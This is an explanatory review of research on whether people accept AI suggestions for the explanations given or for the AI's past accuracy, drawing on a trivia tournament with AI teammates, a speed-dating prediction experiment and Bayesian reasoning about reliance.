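# Whether people accept AI recommendations for their explanations or for the AI's track record

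## Two grounds for accepting an AI's suggestion: its reasons and its record

People can judge an AI system's suggestion in two main ways, by the reasons the system gives and by how often it has been right before. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have run many experiments to find out which of these people rely on, but they have not agreed on an answer. Some think people use the reasons when there are any and fall back on the record when there are none. Others give the record more weight, whether or not the system gives reasons. Still others think reasons make people more willing to accept a suggestion even if it is bad.

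*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which people and AI agents played on the same teams. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine on the periodic table. The human players said nitrogen. Two AI teammates then showed their answers, each with an explanation and a confidence figure. One, RodeRunner, reasoned along the right lines but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other, Magicarp, answered nitrogen with 87% confidence and explained why. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so anyone could check the arithmetic, and the team kept nitrogen. In another part of the game, an AI could buzz in and answer for the team without giving reasons. After hearing a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one AI buzzed in and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence.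 The correct answer was Christ. Its teammates had no reasoning to check, but they had seen it get an answer badly wrong, and they immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

Those two moments differed in much more than whether a reason was given. Experimenters who want a cleaner comparison hold the suggestion fixed. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to spot fabricated hotel reviews. One group saw only the AI's verdict, such as a prediction that the review was fake. A second group saw the same kind of verdict with the words that had most influenced it highlighted. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave some participants a one-line hint ("The correct answer is: A") and others a chat of up to five minutes in which a language model argued for its answer.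 They also controlled the record. Depending on the experiment and the group, the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four rounds.

### Acceptance, trust and delegation

Acceptance means acting on an AI's suggestion, either by adopting its answer or by letting it act. It is a behaviour that an observer can count. Trust is a person's belief that the AI will serve their goal when they depend on it and could be let down. This slightly simplifies the definition that the field took from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people come to rely on machines. They call trust an attitude, which rests on beliefs about the machine and shapes the intention to use it.

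Trust makes people more likely to accept a suggestion, but it doesn't determine whether they do. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but don't have time to switch it on. Schemmer and colleagues describe a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Questionnaire answers about trust in an AI are therefore weak evidence of whether people will accept its next answer.

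An explanation is the reasons or evidence an AI gives for a particular suggestion, not a general account of how the system works. A track record is what a person has seen or been told about how often the AI was right before. People who learn the record by watching the AI need outcome feedback, meaning they find out the right answer after deciding. Without it, they can see little more than how often the AI agreed with them.

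Gor and colleagues distinguish two points at which a person can accept an AI's help. In adoption, the person sees the AI's answer and then decides whether to use it, as the players did with nitrogen. In delegation, the person decides to let the AI act before seeing what it will say or do, as a team does when it leaves an AI free to buzz.

A person who delegates a decision to an AI does so before the AI has made a suggestion, so there is no explanation to judge. The person may remember the AI's explanations for earlier answers, or know who built it and for what purpose, but these are only indirect evidence of how it will do in the new case. How often it has been right on similar questions is direct evidence, and in the trivia tournament, an AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether teams muted it.

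*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the same choice in terms of first-order and second-order decisions. At a fork in a trail, the first-order decision is which path to take, and the second-order decision is how to choose, for example by following a rule or leaving it to a guide. People often decide how they will choose well in advance, so that they don't have to weigh each case as it comes. The paper counts any decision to act on AI advice as delegating, even when the person can see the AI's answer, which is a broader definition than Gor and colleagues use. It covers someone who has already decided to follow the AI on chemistry questions. That person may never read the explanation on the screen, and would then accept the answer based only on the AI's record.

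People can also have reasons to delegate that have little to do with the AI's merits. The National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that handing over a task can make sense even when the AI does it worse than the person would, because it frees the person's attention for something more important.

People are warier of letting an AI act than of asking its opinion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people how three AI advisers replied to everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion at the cost of time with one's children. They then asked which adviser, if any, the participants would consult on a new task, allow to draft a message, or allow to act on their behalf. The dilemmas had no right answer and the new tasks were hypothetical, so participants could not learn how often an adviser was right and had only its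 earlier verdicts and reasons to go on. They chose no adviser in 12% of the choices about consulting and 38% of the choices about acting.

### What a record and an explanation each tell a person

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three bases. Performance is how reliable, predictable and capable the machine is and has been. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it for that purpose. Between people, the counterpart of purpose is goodwill, including whether an adviser has a motive to lie.

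An explanation sets out the steps or evidence behind an AI's answer, so it mainly informs people about the AI's process, while a track record informs them about its performance. RodeRunner's explanation let the players see that its method was sound but its sum was wrong. A count of its past successes could not have shown them this.

Explanations correspond only loosely to what Lee and See meant by process. They meant a machine's general methods, whereas an explanation covers a single answer, so a user needs to read many explanations to learn those methods. An explanation can also misdescribe the process. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, cites research on cases where only the explanation or only the AI's answer is correct.

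Reasons can also bear on purpose. Park and colleagues asked participants whom they would turn to for advice on a dilemma. The largest group, 40%, chose the adviser that argued from the participant's own leading value but recommended the option that this value weighed against. Participants seem to have cared more about shared values than about getting a recommendation they liked. The National Academies treat explanation as a way to convey information about all three bases.

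People also infer one ground from the other. Someone who has watched an AI answer fifty questions correctly may conclude that its method is sound without examining it, and someone who understands the method can estimate how well the AI will do before it has a record. This makes experiments on the two grounds harder to interpret, because a good explanation may raise acceptance partly by changing how accurate people expect the AI to be, and a good record may lead people to read the next explanation more charitably. Lee and See add that trust suffers when the grounds conflict, and that trust based on only one ground can be volatile. A user who knows only that the AI has been right many times in a row has little other reason to trust it after it makes a mistake.

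### How researchers measure acceptance

Most experiments use the judge-advisor system, a design that psychologists developed to study advice from humans. The participant gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used some version of this sequence. The first answer helps researchers tell whether a person who ends up agreeing with the AI accepted its suggestion or already thought the same.

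The switch rate is the share of cases in which people change their first answer after seeing the AI's. Some researchers calculate it over all cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree, because people can't switch to an answer they already hold.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 20 two-option questions, and the AI disagrees with each of them on 10. The AI is right on 6 of those 10, and the human is right on the other 4. Ana and Ben both switch to the AI's answer 5 times, so each has a switch rate of 50% of disagreements, or 25% of all questions. But Ana switches to a right answer 3 times and a wrong one twice, while Ben switches to a right answer all 5 times.

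| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, out of 10 disagreements | 5 (50%) | 5 (50%) |
| Over-reliance: own right answer given up, out of 4 | 2 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
| Under-reliance: right AI answer refused, out of 6 | 3 (50%) | 1 (17%) |
| Right final answers, out of 10 disagreements | 5 | 9 |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice, especially when it replaces one's own correct answer. Under-reliance is rejecting correct AI advice when one's own answer is wrong. These two measures can distinguish Ana from Ben, which the switch rate cannot do.

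Researchers count over-reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis found that about half of the experiments used a broad count, which includes every case where the AI is wrong and the person ends up wrong too. Schemmer and colleagues use a strict count, limited to people whose first answer was right, because someone who was already wrong has not been misled. The choice can change the result considerably. If Ana and the AI shared the same wrong answer on 3 further questions and she stayed with it, the broad count would put her over-reliance at 5 out of 7, or 71%, instead of 50%. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw only the AI's verdicts gave up a right first answer for wrong advice 28% of the time on the strict count. They under-relied on the AI much more often, refusing its advice 70% of the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong.

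Guo and colleagues separate how often a person accepts an AI's suggestions from how well the person picks the cases, and this distinction helps explain Ana's mistakes. With 5 switches, the best possible result is 9 right answers, which Ben got. A sixth well-chosen switch would have made it 10. So of the 5 right answers Ana missed, 1 is due to switching too rarely and 4 to switching in the wrong places. She would have got 6 right by following the AI every time. Perfect selection is a simplification, since real cases rarely show so clearly who is right. Knowing the AI's record helps a person decide how often to accept its suggestions. To pick the right cases, they need information about the case itself, which an explanation might provide.

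Guo and colleagues use the same framework to object to how the term "over-reliance" is usually used. They would apply it only when a person accepts an AI's answers more often than an ideal reasoner with the same information would. If an AI is right 70% of the time, the person does worse alone, and nothing in the case reveals an error, then accepting every answer is the best policy, even though three in ten acceptances will be wrong. How much harm each error does is a separate question, and in a team it can differ greatly between a wrong acceptance and a wrong refusal.

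When the answer is a number, people can go part of the way, and researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who expects a journey to take 40 minutes, hears 60 from the AI and settles on 45 has moved 5 minutes out of a possible 20, a weight of 0.25. No movement gives 0 and full adoption gives 1. The weight can become extreme when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of 59, advice of 60 and a final estimate of 63, it is 4. One analysis in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore keeps only rounds where the gap between the first estimate and the advice is at least five units, and limits the weights to the range from 0 to 1. This hides cases where people overshoot the advice or move away from it.

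In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on the result. The employees then saw an AI's recommended split and could revise their own. The average weight on the recommendation was 0.41, but this combines the 19% who changed nothing with the rest, who moved about halfway to the recommendation (0.51). Half of the participants also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. On a related measure, their uptake of the advice was roughly a quarter higher than the others', but chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the experiment neither establishes nor rules out a modest effect of the explanation.

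### A yardstick for combining the two

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much each ground should count. The figures that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose an AI has been right on 70% of past questions. Before reading its explanation, a person should give its next answer a 70% chance of being right. Suppose also that the person finds the explanation convincing for 80% of the AI's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 56 of the 70 right ones and 21 of the 30 wrong ones would then come with a convincing explanation. The answer is right in 56 of those 77 cases, or about 73%, so a convincing explanation should raise the person's confidence by only about three percentage points.

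Now let the explanation convince for 80% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones. The person is convinced by 56 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and belief should rise to about 82%. In general:

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers that convince ÷ share of wrong answers that convince)

If the two shares are equal, the multiplier is 1, and the explanation should not change a person's confidence in the answer, however well it reads. An explanation should affect that confidence only as much as it helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

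In the 80-and-40 case, an unconvincing explanation should lower a person's belief that the AI is right to about 44%, which is low enough to refuse its suggestion on a two-option question. In the 80-and-70 case, it should lower belief only to about 61%. The person should then accept the suggestion whether or not the explanation convinces them, so reading it cannot improve the decision. If the AI has been right only 30% of the time, even a convincing explanation in the 80-and-40 case should raise belief to no more than 46%, which is still too low to accept the suggestion.

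When judging an AI's suggestion, people should start from how often the AI is right on that kind of question. Lee and See stress that trust should be specific to the function a machine is performing. An AI that is right on 70% of all questions may be right on 90% of those about literature and 40% of those about music.

The value of an explanation also depends on who reads it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that a perfect reasoner who already has the details of the case and the AI's answer gains nothing from an explanation derived from them, because it adds no information. Explanations can help people because people do not extract all the information in front of them. The shares of 80% and 40% therefore depend on the reader as well as the text. The proof assumes that the reader already has everything the explanation draws on. A language model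 that cites a fact the reader did not know supplies new evidence, which could change the mind of even a perfect reasoner.

A person usually has some evidence of their own, which may overlap with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models someone who treats an AI's recommendation as independent when both have drawn on the same facts. For example, a physician who does not realise that the AI has already used the test results may count them twice. In the model, when the overlap is moderate, a person helped by a weak AI makes worse decisions than they would alone. An explanation could reveal the overlap by listing the test results among the AI's evidence, but it could also do harm by repeating what the physician already knows in a form that feels like confirmation.

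The hardest figures to learn are how often an AI's explanations convince people when it is right and when it is wrong. A person can learn from a counter on the screen that an AI is right 70% of the time. To learn the other two figures, they have to find out whether the AI was right in many cases and remember how persuasive each explanation seemed before they knew the answer.

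## The view that explanations decide when present and the record when they are absent

On the either-or view, people judge an AI's suggestion by its explanation when there is one and fall back on the AI's track record when there isn't. The argument for this view is that a person has to decide about one answer, and an explanation bears directly on that answer, while a track record is an average over past answers. If an AI has been right on 70% of questions, people can't tell from the record whether its next answer will be right or wrong.

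When a person can check every step of an explanation, the AI's track record adds almost nothing. For example, the element midway between boron and fluorine is nitrogen, whether Magicarp got nine of its last ten questions right or only one.

Dan Sperber, a cognitive scientist, makes a similar case about communication between people. *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument*, a page from PERITIA, a research project on trust in experts, summarises his view that listeners who doubt a speaker's honesty or competence can still accept an argument if they can assess it independently of who is making it. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) says that the main problem with relying on what others tell us is their interests and honesty, more than their competence. This strengthens the case for reasons, because a long run of right answers can't rule out an adviser who misleads people only when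 doing so benefits the adviser. *Trust based on bias* notes that vigilance, on this account, can target either the content of a message or its source. On the either-or view, people examine the content when they have reasons to examine, and the source when they don't.

According to the same summary of Sperber's position, however, audiences often cannot properly assess an expert's argument, and the expert can then use it to impress or intimidate them rather than convince them. This matters for the either-or view because people can be given an explanation they cannot check.

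Under Bayes' rule, how much the record should matter depends on how well readers can check the explanation. Suppose one AI was right on 70% of past questions and another on 40%. If readers can check nearly every step, explanations might convince them for 95% of right answers and only 1% of wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise their belief in the answer to 99.6% for the first AI and 98.4% for the second, so a 30-point gap in the record shrinks to about one point. If explanations instead convince them for 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, belief should rise to 82% and 57%, and the record still matters considerably. Ignoring the record is therefore reasonable when explanations are easy to check, but a mistake when they are merely plausible. The either-or view is about what people actually do, and its strict form implies that they ignore the record in both cases.

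Interviews give some support to the other half of the view, that people fall back on the record. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, reports that users generally know too little to judge how an AI reaches its decisions, so they judge it by its performance instead. Most wanted to know its accuracy on test data, and some wanted to try it themselves. But they were describing what would earn their trust, and people may act differently when they receive an actual recommendation.

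An experiment could test the view by varying both grounds at once. The acceptance rates below are invented, to show what each account predicts.

| | Good record | Bad record | Difference made by the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Explanation, if the strict either-or view is right | 70% | 70% | None |
| Explanation, if people combine the two grounds | 90% | 55% | 35 points |

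The average level of acceptance is weak evidence here, because it could rise, fall or stay the same when an explanation appears, whichever account is true. On the strict view, an explanation should eliminate the difference in acceptance between AIs with good and bad records, while on a milder version it should only reduce that difference. Jones and colleagues later tested this in a randomised experiment, but the two studies that best illustrate the view did not.

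### Predicting when a picture-answering system will fail

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest early statement of the view. The study used a system that answered short questions about photographs, such as "What is the man doing?", by picking from 3,000 candidate answers. The system was much simpler than today's language models and could not argue for its answers in conversation.

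In each trial, the 90 participants saw the photograph and the question, predicted whether the system would answer correctly, and rated their confidence in that prediction. They did not answer the question themselves. They then saw the correct answer along with the system's five most likely answers and their probabilities, so everyone learned about the system's record as they went. The researchers excluded yes-or-no and counting questions, and did not tell participants in advance how accurate the system was.

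One group of 15 never saw an explanation. Each of the other five groups, also of 15, alternated between blocks of five trials with explanations and blocks without. Some saw a heat map of the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the system. Others saw outlines of the relevant objects, diagrams of how the objects were related, or short written descriptions. Only part of this material came from the system itself. The object outlines and descriptions drew on labels that people had written for the photographs, which the researchers filtered according to which parts of the photograph had influenced the system.

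Over 10,513 trials, the groups with explanations predicted whether the system would succeed better than the group without them. The improvement was clear when the system was wrong, but could have been due to chance when it was right. This favours explanations, since an AI's average record does not help people spot its individual errors. But the explanations could also mislead. When the system was wrong, people who rated an explanation as more helpful tended to make worse predictions.

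The either-or finding concerns confidence. Alipour and colleagues write that people's confidence came mainly from the system's performance in earlier trials when they saw no explanations, but that explanations affected it directly when they were given. As evidence, they report that among people whose predictions were right, confidence was consistently higher in the explanation groups.

That comparison shows that the explanations added something, but not that people stopped using the record. Participants in the explanation groups also learned after every trial whether the system had been right. Testing whether they gave its past performance less weight would have required varying that performance, or at least relating each person's confidence to the results they had just seen, and the researchers report no such test. The group without explanations may not have relied mainly on the record either.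 They could also see the photograph and the question, and a blurry picture or an odd question is a reason for doubt regardless of the system's record.

Interviews after the sessions complicate the view further. When the system was wrong, the people who predicted best were those who relied heavily on the explanations and those who ignored them. The second group said they had gone by their general sense of the system and by similar earlier trials. So some people do seem to rely on only the explanations or only their experience of the system, but the presence of an explanation did not determine which they used.

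The study also asked participants to predict an AI's success before seeing its answer, rather than measuring whether they accepted the answer. This is closer to deciding whether to delegate a task than to weighing a suggestion.

Newer studies give mixed results on whether explanations raise confidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested an AI adviser with people who draw up nurses' rotas. They welcomed its explanations and spent time looking at them, but the explanations made no significant difference to how much of the advice they accepted or how confident they felt. The paper suggests that people took the explanations as reassurance and did not weigh them as evidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7%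 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither result rules out the either-or view, because people could change what they base a decision on without changing how often they accept advice. But if people barely weigh an explanation, it is unlikely to have replaced the track record as the basis for their decision.

### The trivia tournament

The tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* is closer to real use, because skilled people had something to win and worked with the same AIs for hours. It also includes both kinds of decision: whether to delegate to an AI without seeing an explanation, and whether to adopt its recommendation after seeing one. Some figures differ between the paper's preprint and the version in the *Findings* volume of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The figures below are from the preprint unless the text names the *Findings* version.

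Gor and colleagues ran one tournament in person and one online in June 2025. The 23 players had from one to more than seven years of competitive experience, and several had appeared on national game shows. They formed nine teams of up to three and played 24 games. Outside participants had built the 16 AI agents in an open competition, using models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since outperformed. The agents' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%. The question writers had tried to make the questions hard for both people and AIs, in different ways.

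Before each round, every team drafted two AI teammates, with the weakest team choosing first. Players knew the agents only by nickname. They started with no information about how good the agents were and learned by watching them.

A game consisted of 20 cycles, each opening with a "tossup", in which a moderator read clues that went from hard to easy. Any player or AI could buzz to interrupt and answer. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong answer before the end of the question lost 5 points and barred the whole team from answering that question. Between cycles, a team could mute an AI, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game.

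The team that won the tossup got a three-part "bonus" question, worth 10 points a part. For each part, the players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw their two AIs' answers, each with a confidence figure and a short explanation, and gave a final answer. Only the final answer counted, and wrong answers in the bonus lost no points. Muted AIs still took part in the bonuses, so a team could stop an AI from acting and still take its advice.

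Gor and colleagues count 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions. The 387 are tossup responses, each counted as a decision because the team had either left its AIs free to buzz or muted them. Teams actively muted an AI only about 150 times.

### What teams went by when they muted an AI

An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether teams muted it, but teams also considered the topic. They muted AIs up to 30% more on subjects where the AIs did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning, and left them free to buzz on literature and military history. Teams' choices in the draft also followed the AIs' accuracy. In the in-person tournament, teams' ranking of the AIs closely matched the accuracy of the AIs' buzzes, with a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. The online correlation was 0.67, which is less certain because each tournament had only eight AIs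 to rank.

According to the paper's estimates, eight of the nine teams scored more by muting AIs based on their track records than they would have by leaving them active throughout. Together they achieved 79% of the gain that a team could have made if it had known in advance how every AI would do on every question. The exception was a strong team that muted its AIs too readily.

Their timing was poor, though. Compared with the same ideal, 73% of mutings came too late, after the AI had already had a chance to lose points, and 18% came too early, by nearly ten questions on average. The paper also says that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, which doesn't fit these figures. The early mutings alone would make the average less than two questions early, and the late ones would reduce it further. A record takes time to build up, so a team that waits for enough evidence will see some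 wrong buzzes first, but a team that reacts to one terrible answer, such as "Willy Wonka" for Christ, may mute an AI that would have been useful.

All of this fits the either-or view, but it doesn't favour it over its rivals. People deciding whether to mute future buzzes had no explanations for them to read. They would have muted in the same way if they always put the record first, or if they combined all the reasons they had.

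### What teams went by when they adopted an answer

The bonuses are a harder test, because explanations came with every AI answer. Teams used this help well overall, going from 42.8% correct on their first answers to 81.7% on their final ones. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have scored 59.4%, and always picking the one that was right would have scored 77.6%.

To find out why teams revised their answers, one of the researchers, an experienced trivia player, watched recordings of the deliberations and noted what each team cited. In the table below, the middle column gives the shares from the paper's main text. The right-hand column, from the appendix, covers the 307 revisions where the team was not simply adopting an answer both AIs gave.

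| Reason for the revised answer | Share of revisions | Share where AI agreement did not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs agreed | 54.8% | – |
| Players' own knowledge | 35.0% | 75.2% |
| An AI's explanation | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| An AI's confidence figure | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| An AI's reputation | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| No clear basis | 1.5% | 7.2% |

These figures fit poorly with the view that explanations, when present, decide whether people accept a recommendation. Teams cited explanations more often than reputation, as the view predicts, but in the right-hand column the difference was about 30 cases to 13. They relied far more on whether the AIs agreed with each other and on what the players themselves knew, neither of which the view takes into account.

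However, the count probably understates the role of explanations. The appendix lists a revision under "the AIs agreed" whenever both AIs gave the same answer and the team adopted it, even if the team found both explanations convincing. The coder could also record only what players said aloud, and a player may be persuaded by an explanation but announce only the answer. Players' own knowledge is also hard to separate from explanations, because a player needs some knowledge to judge whether an explanation is sound.

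It may also be too high because some players may have had an advantage. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, published by the tournament's organisers, lists one of the paper's co-authors and two people whom the paper thanks for writing questions among the prize-winning players. The paper does not discuss whether any of them had an advantage.

Individual moments from the tournament can illustrate reliance on either explanations or track record. On one bonus, Magicarp agreed with the players' first answer with 95% confidence, while another AI disagreed with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, and one of them said "I trust [System 1's] citation more", because it drew on the wording of the question. They switched because of the explanation, despite Magicarp's agreement and higher confidence, and the new answer was right. Another team settled a choice with "trust System 1, not System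 7, bro", going by reputation even though they had explanations on the screen.

Agreement had a large effect on mistakes. In 31 cases, the players' first answer was wrong, one AI supported it, and the other AI had the right answer. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of these cases. They abandoned a correct first answer in 8 of 62 cases when neither AI supported it, compared with about 3 of 604 when at least one did. Relying on agreement is often sensible, since two AIs built in different ways are less likely to make the same mistake. But agreement is neither an explanation nor a track record, the two grounds in the either-or view, and it influenced teams even though they could see explanations.

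Mistakes were rare. Gor and colleagues put under-reliance at 3.9% and over-reliance at 1.7%, and the *Findings* version has 3.7% and 1.5%. The true rates are probably higher, because the counts behind these figures seem to include many cases with no right AI answer to adopt or no wrong one to resist. The appendix defines under-reliance as keeping a wrong first answer when the right one appears somewhere in the AIs' output, and over-reliance as abandoning a right first answer when at least one AI is wrong. No decision can belong to both groups, yet the printed counts, 998 and 666, add up to more than the study's 1,440 decisions. In another table in the preprint, teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which implies that they missed 5.6% of their chances.

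Even so, the researchers were surprised by how rarely players relied too much on the AIs, according to Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*. They found that skilled players often trusted their own knowledge and were frequently right to. But QANTA describes a question whose answer was Luxembourg City, on which teams that had been discussing Luxembourg moved towards the AIs' suggestions of Bonn and Brussels.

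### Which explanations people followed

The best evidence in the tournament that explanations mattered comes from comparing different explanations. Gor and colleagues report that explanations citing specific clues from the question helped teams drop wrong answers 12% more often. If so, players were responding to what the explanations contained, not just to being given one.

This can be true even though players cited explanations for only 4.4% of revisions. The 12% comes from comparing better explanations with worse ones, and an explanation can change a player's decision without the player mentioning it. But the paper gives no table or statistical test for the figure, and doesn't make clear whether it means 12 percentage points or 12% more than some baseline.

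The researchers also measured 57 features of each explanation, from its length to the quality of its reasoning, which the language model GPT-4o rated. They then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and which of two explanations the players went with.

The features that best predicted a right answer concerned the explanation's substance. A rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question distinguished right answers from wrong ones 76% of the time, and a rating of the reasoning's coherence did so 72% of the time. More superficial features predicted players' choices. Quotation marks predicted them 70% of the time, similarity in meaning to the question 66%, and shared words 63%. Citing specific clues as evidence was the only leading feature associated with both right answers and players' choices.

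If this contrast is real, it limits what explanations can do for people. Quotation marks make an explanation convincing without making the answer much more likely to be right, so by Bayes' rule, people who follow such explanations should still give weight to the AI's track record.

There are reasons for caution about the contrast. The *Findings* version shows that the results on correctness rest on 3,720 explanations and those on players' choices on only 90. With 57 features and 90 choices, a few features will look important by chance. GPT-4o may also have recognised some wrong answers and marked down the reasoning behind them, in which case its ratings would predict correctness better than a player could from the text alone. And a 76% success rate is only about 17 points better than always guessing "right", since the AIs were right about 59% of the time.

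### How far the tournament supports the either-or view

Teams in the tournament went by the record when they had no explanation and by other things when they had one. This fits the either-or view, but the two decisions differed in several ways at once, so the explanation may not be the reason for the change.

| | Muting an AI | Adopting an AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | Not yet given | On the screen |
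| Explanation | None for the coming question | One with each answer |
| Discussion | No conferring before a buzz | Players confer before the final answer |
| Cost of a wrong answer | 5 points and a lockout | No points deducted |
| Reach of the decision | The rest of the game | One part of one question |

Seeing the answer could by itself explain much of the difference. People often recognise a right answer that they couldn't recall, such as a composer's name. A player who recognises the answer needs neither an explanation nor a record. If the organisers had removed every explanation from the bonuses, teams would probably still have relied less on the record there than when deciding whom to mute.

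The penalties and the discussion matter too. Teams lose points for a wrong buzz but not for a wrong bonus answer, so a team may reasonably want stronger evidence before it lets an AI buzz, though the exact threshold depends on the scoring. In the bonuses, players could also pool what they knew and talk each other out of an AI's suggestion. Muting an AI applies to many future questions, so an average is the right kind of information for that decision even when plenty of reasons are available.

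Gor and colleagues acknowledge that their study is observational. They did not assign explanations or records at random, and they note that a confident AI may also give better explanations or happen to face easier questions. Their analysis of adoption relates players' choices to agreement, confidence and the text of the explanations. It does not test whether an AI's recent accuracy affected adoption once players could read its explanation, which is the comparison the either-or view depends on.

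Experience may have mattered there. When the two AIs disagreed, teams went from picking the right one 27.1% of the time to 75.0% over the course of the tournament (87.5% in the *Findings* version). Gor and colleagues take this as evidence that teams were not deferring blindly. There would be less reason to expect such an improvement if players had judged each explanation purely on its merits, with no memory of the AI behind it. Players may have been learning which AIs to believe, in which case the record still counted when explanations were shown, or they may have been learning to read explanations better. The improvement may also be partly due to changes in the questions' themes and in each team's AIs from round to round.

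The organisers have since changed the game so that the AIs' records matter in the bonuses too. Under QANTA's *Human Rules* for 2026, a right bonus answer earns 10 points if the team doesn't look at the AIs' output and 5 if it does. Players must decide whether an AI's help is worth giving up 5 points before they see its answer or its reasons, so they have to rely mainly on its record. Explanations can influence only the teams that choose to look.

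## The view that the record matters more, with or without explanations

Some researchers think people decide whether to accept an AI's recommendations mainly by how often it has been right, whether or not it explains itself. If so, a good record should increase acceptance about as much with an explanation as without one, contrary to the either-or view.

One argument for this view is that most people can't use most explanations to check an AI's recommendation. A patient who learns that an AI gave weight to her age and blood pressure still can't tell whether its diagnosis is right. If she learns that its last nine diagnoses were right, she has useful evidence even if she knows no medicine. Research by César Hidalgo and colleagues, cited in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), also suggests that people judge machines by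 their outcomes but other people by their intentions.

But people don't always accept recommendations from an algorithm with a good record. Ahn and colleagues also cite a 1996 review in which William Grove and Paul Meehl collected 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions about health with those of algorithms. The algorithms did better in 64 studies, about equally well in 64 and worse in only 8, yet clinicians rarely used algorithms. Many clinicians may not have known these results or doubted that they applied to their own patients. The view is more plausible when people watch the record build up.

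### Predicting second dates with and without feedback

The best evidence for this view comes from two experiments by Ahn and colleagues, with 800 and 711 participants. Each participant judged twelve couples who had met at a speed-dating event, with the first two as practice. They read details such as how the two people had rated each other on qualities like ambition and how closely their interests matched, and estimated how likely the couple was to want a second date. They then went through the couples again with an AI's predictions and could revise their estimates. The AI was a conventional statistical model that was right about 79% of the time, and its predictions were better than the participants' on average. More accurate final estimates earned a bigger bonus.

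The researchers randomly varied what else people saw. Some got only the AI's prediction. Others also got a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions across all couples, and a third group got the prediction with a chart of the factors behind it for that couple. Only the second kind of chart explains an individual prediction. Some people in each group also got outcome feedback, so they learned after each final estimate whether the couple had gone on a second date.

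Ahn and colleagues measured acceptance by the weight of advice, excluding cases where the AI's prediction was within 15 percentage points of the person's first estimate. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's weights usually varied. The paper gives only the 95% ranges, shown in brackets, and the single figures are their midpoints.

| Effect on weight of advice | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
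|---|---|---|
| Feedback, without a chart | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
| General chart, without feedback | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) |
| Chart for the couple, without feedback | 0.13 (−0.004 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |
| Change in feedback's effect with a general chart | −0.04 (−0.24 to 0.16) | −0.05 (−0.29 to 0.19) |
| Change in feedback's effect with a chart for the couple | 0.03 (−0.17 to 0.23) | −0.16 (−0.39 to 0.08) |

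Feedback clearly raised acceptance in both experiments, but the effect was modest. An increase of 0.3 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 62nd percentile. The charts' effects were smaller and less certain. In the first experiment, the general chart's effect was no longer significant when the researchers changed the 15-point cut-off, while the effect of feedback remained significant.

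The charts seem more likely to have had a small effect than none. The estimate for the couple's own chart narrowly missed statistical significance in each experiment, but it was almost the same in both, at about half the effect of feedback.

The last two rows of the table are the most directly relevant to the either-or view. Ahn and colleagues predicted that feedback would matter most when people had no chart, as the milder version of that view implies, but found no significant interaction. The ranges are wide, however, so we can't conclude much from either experiment alone.

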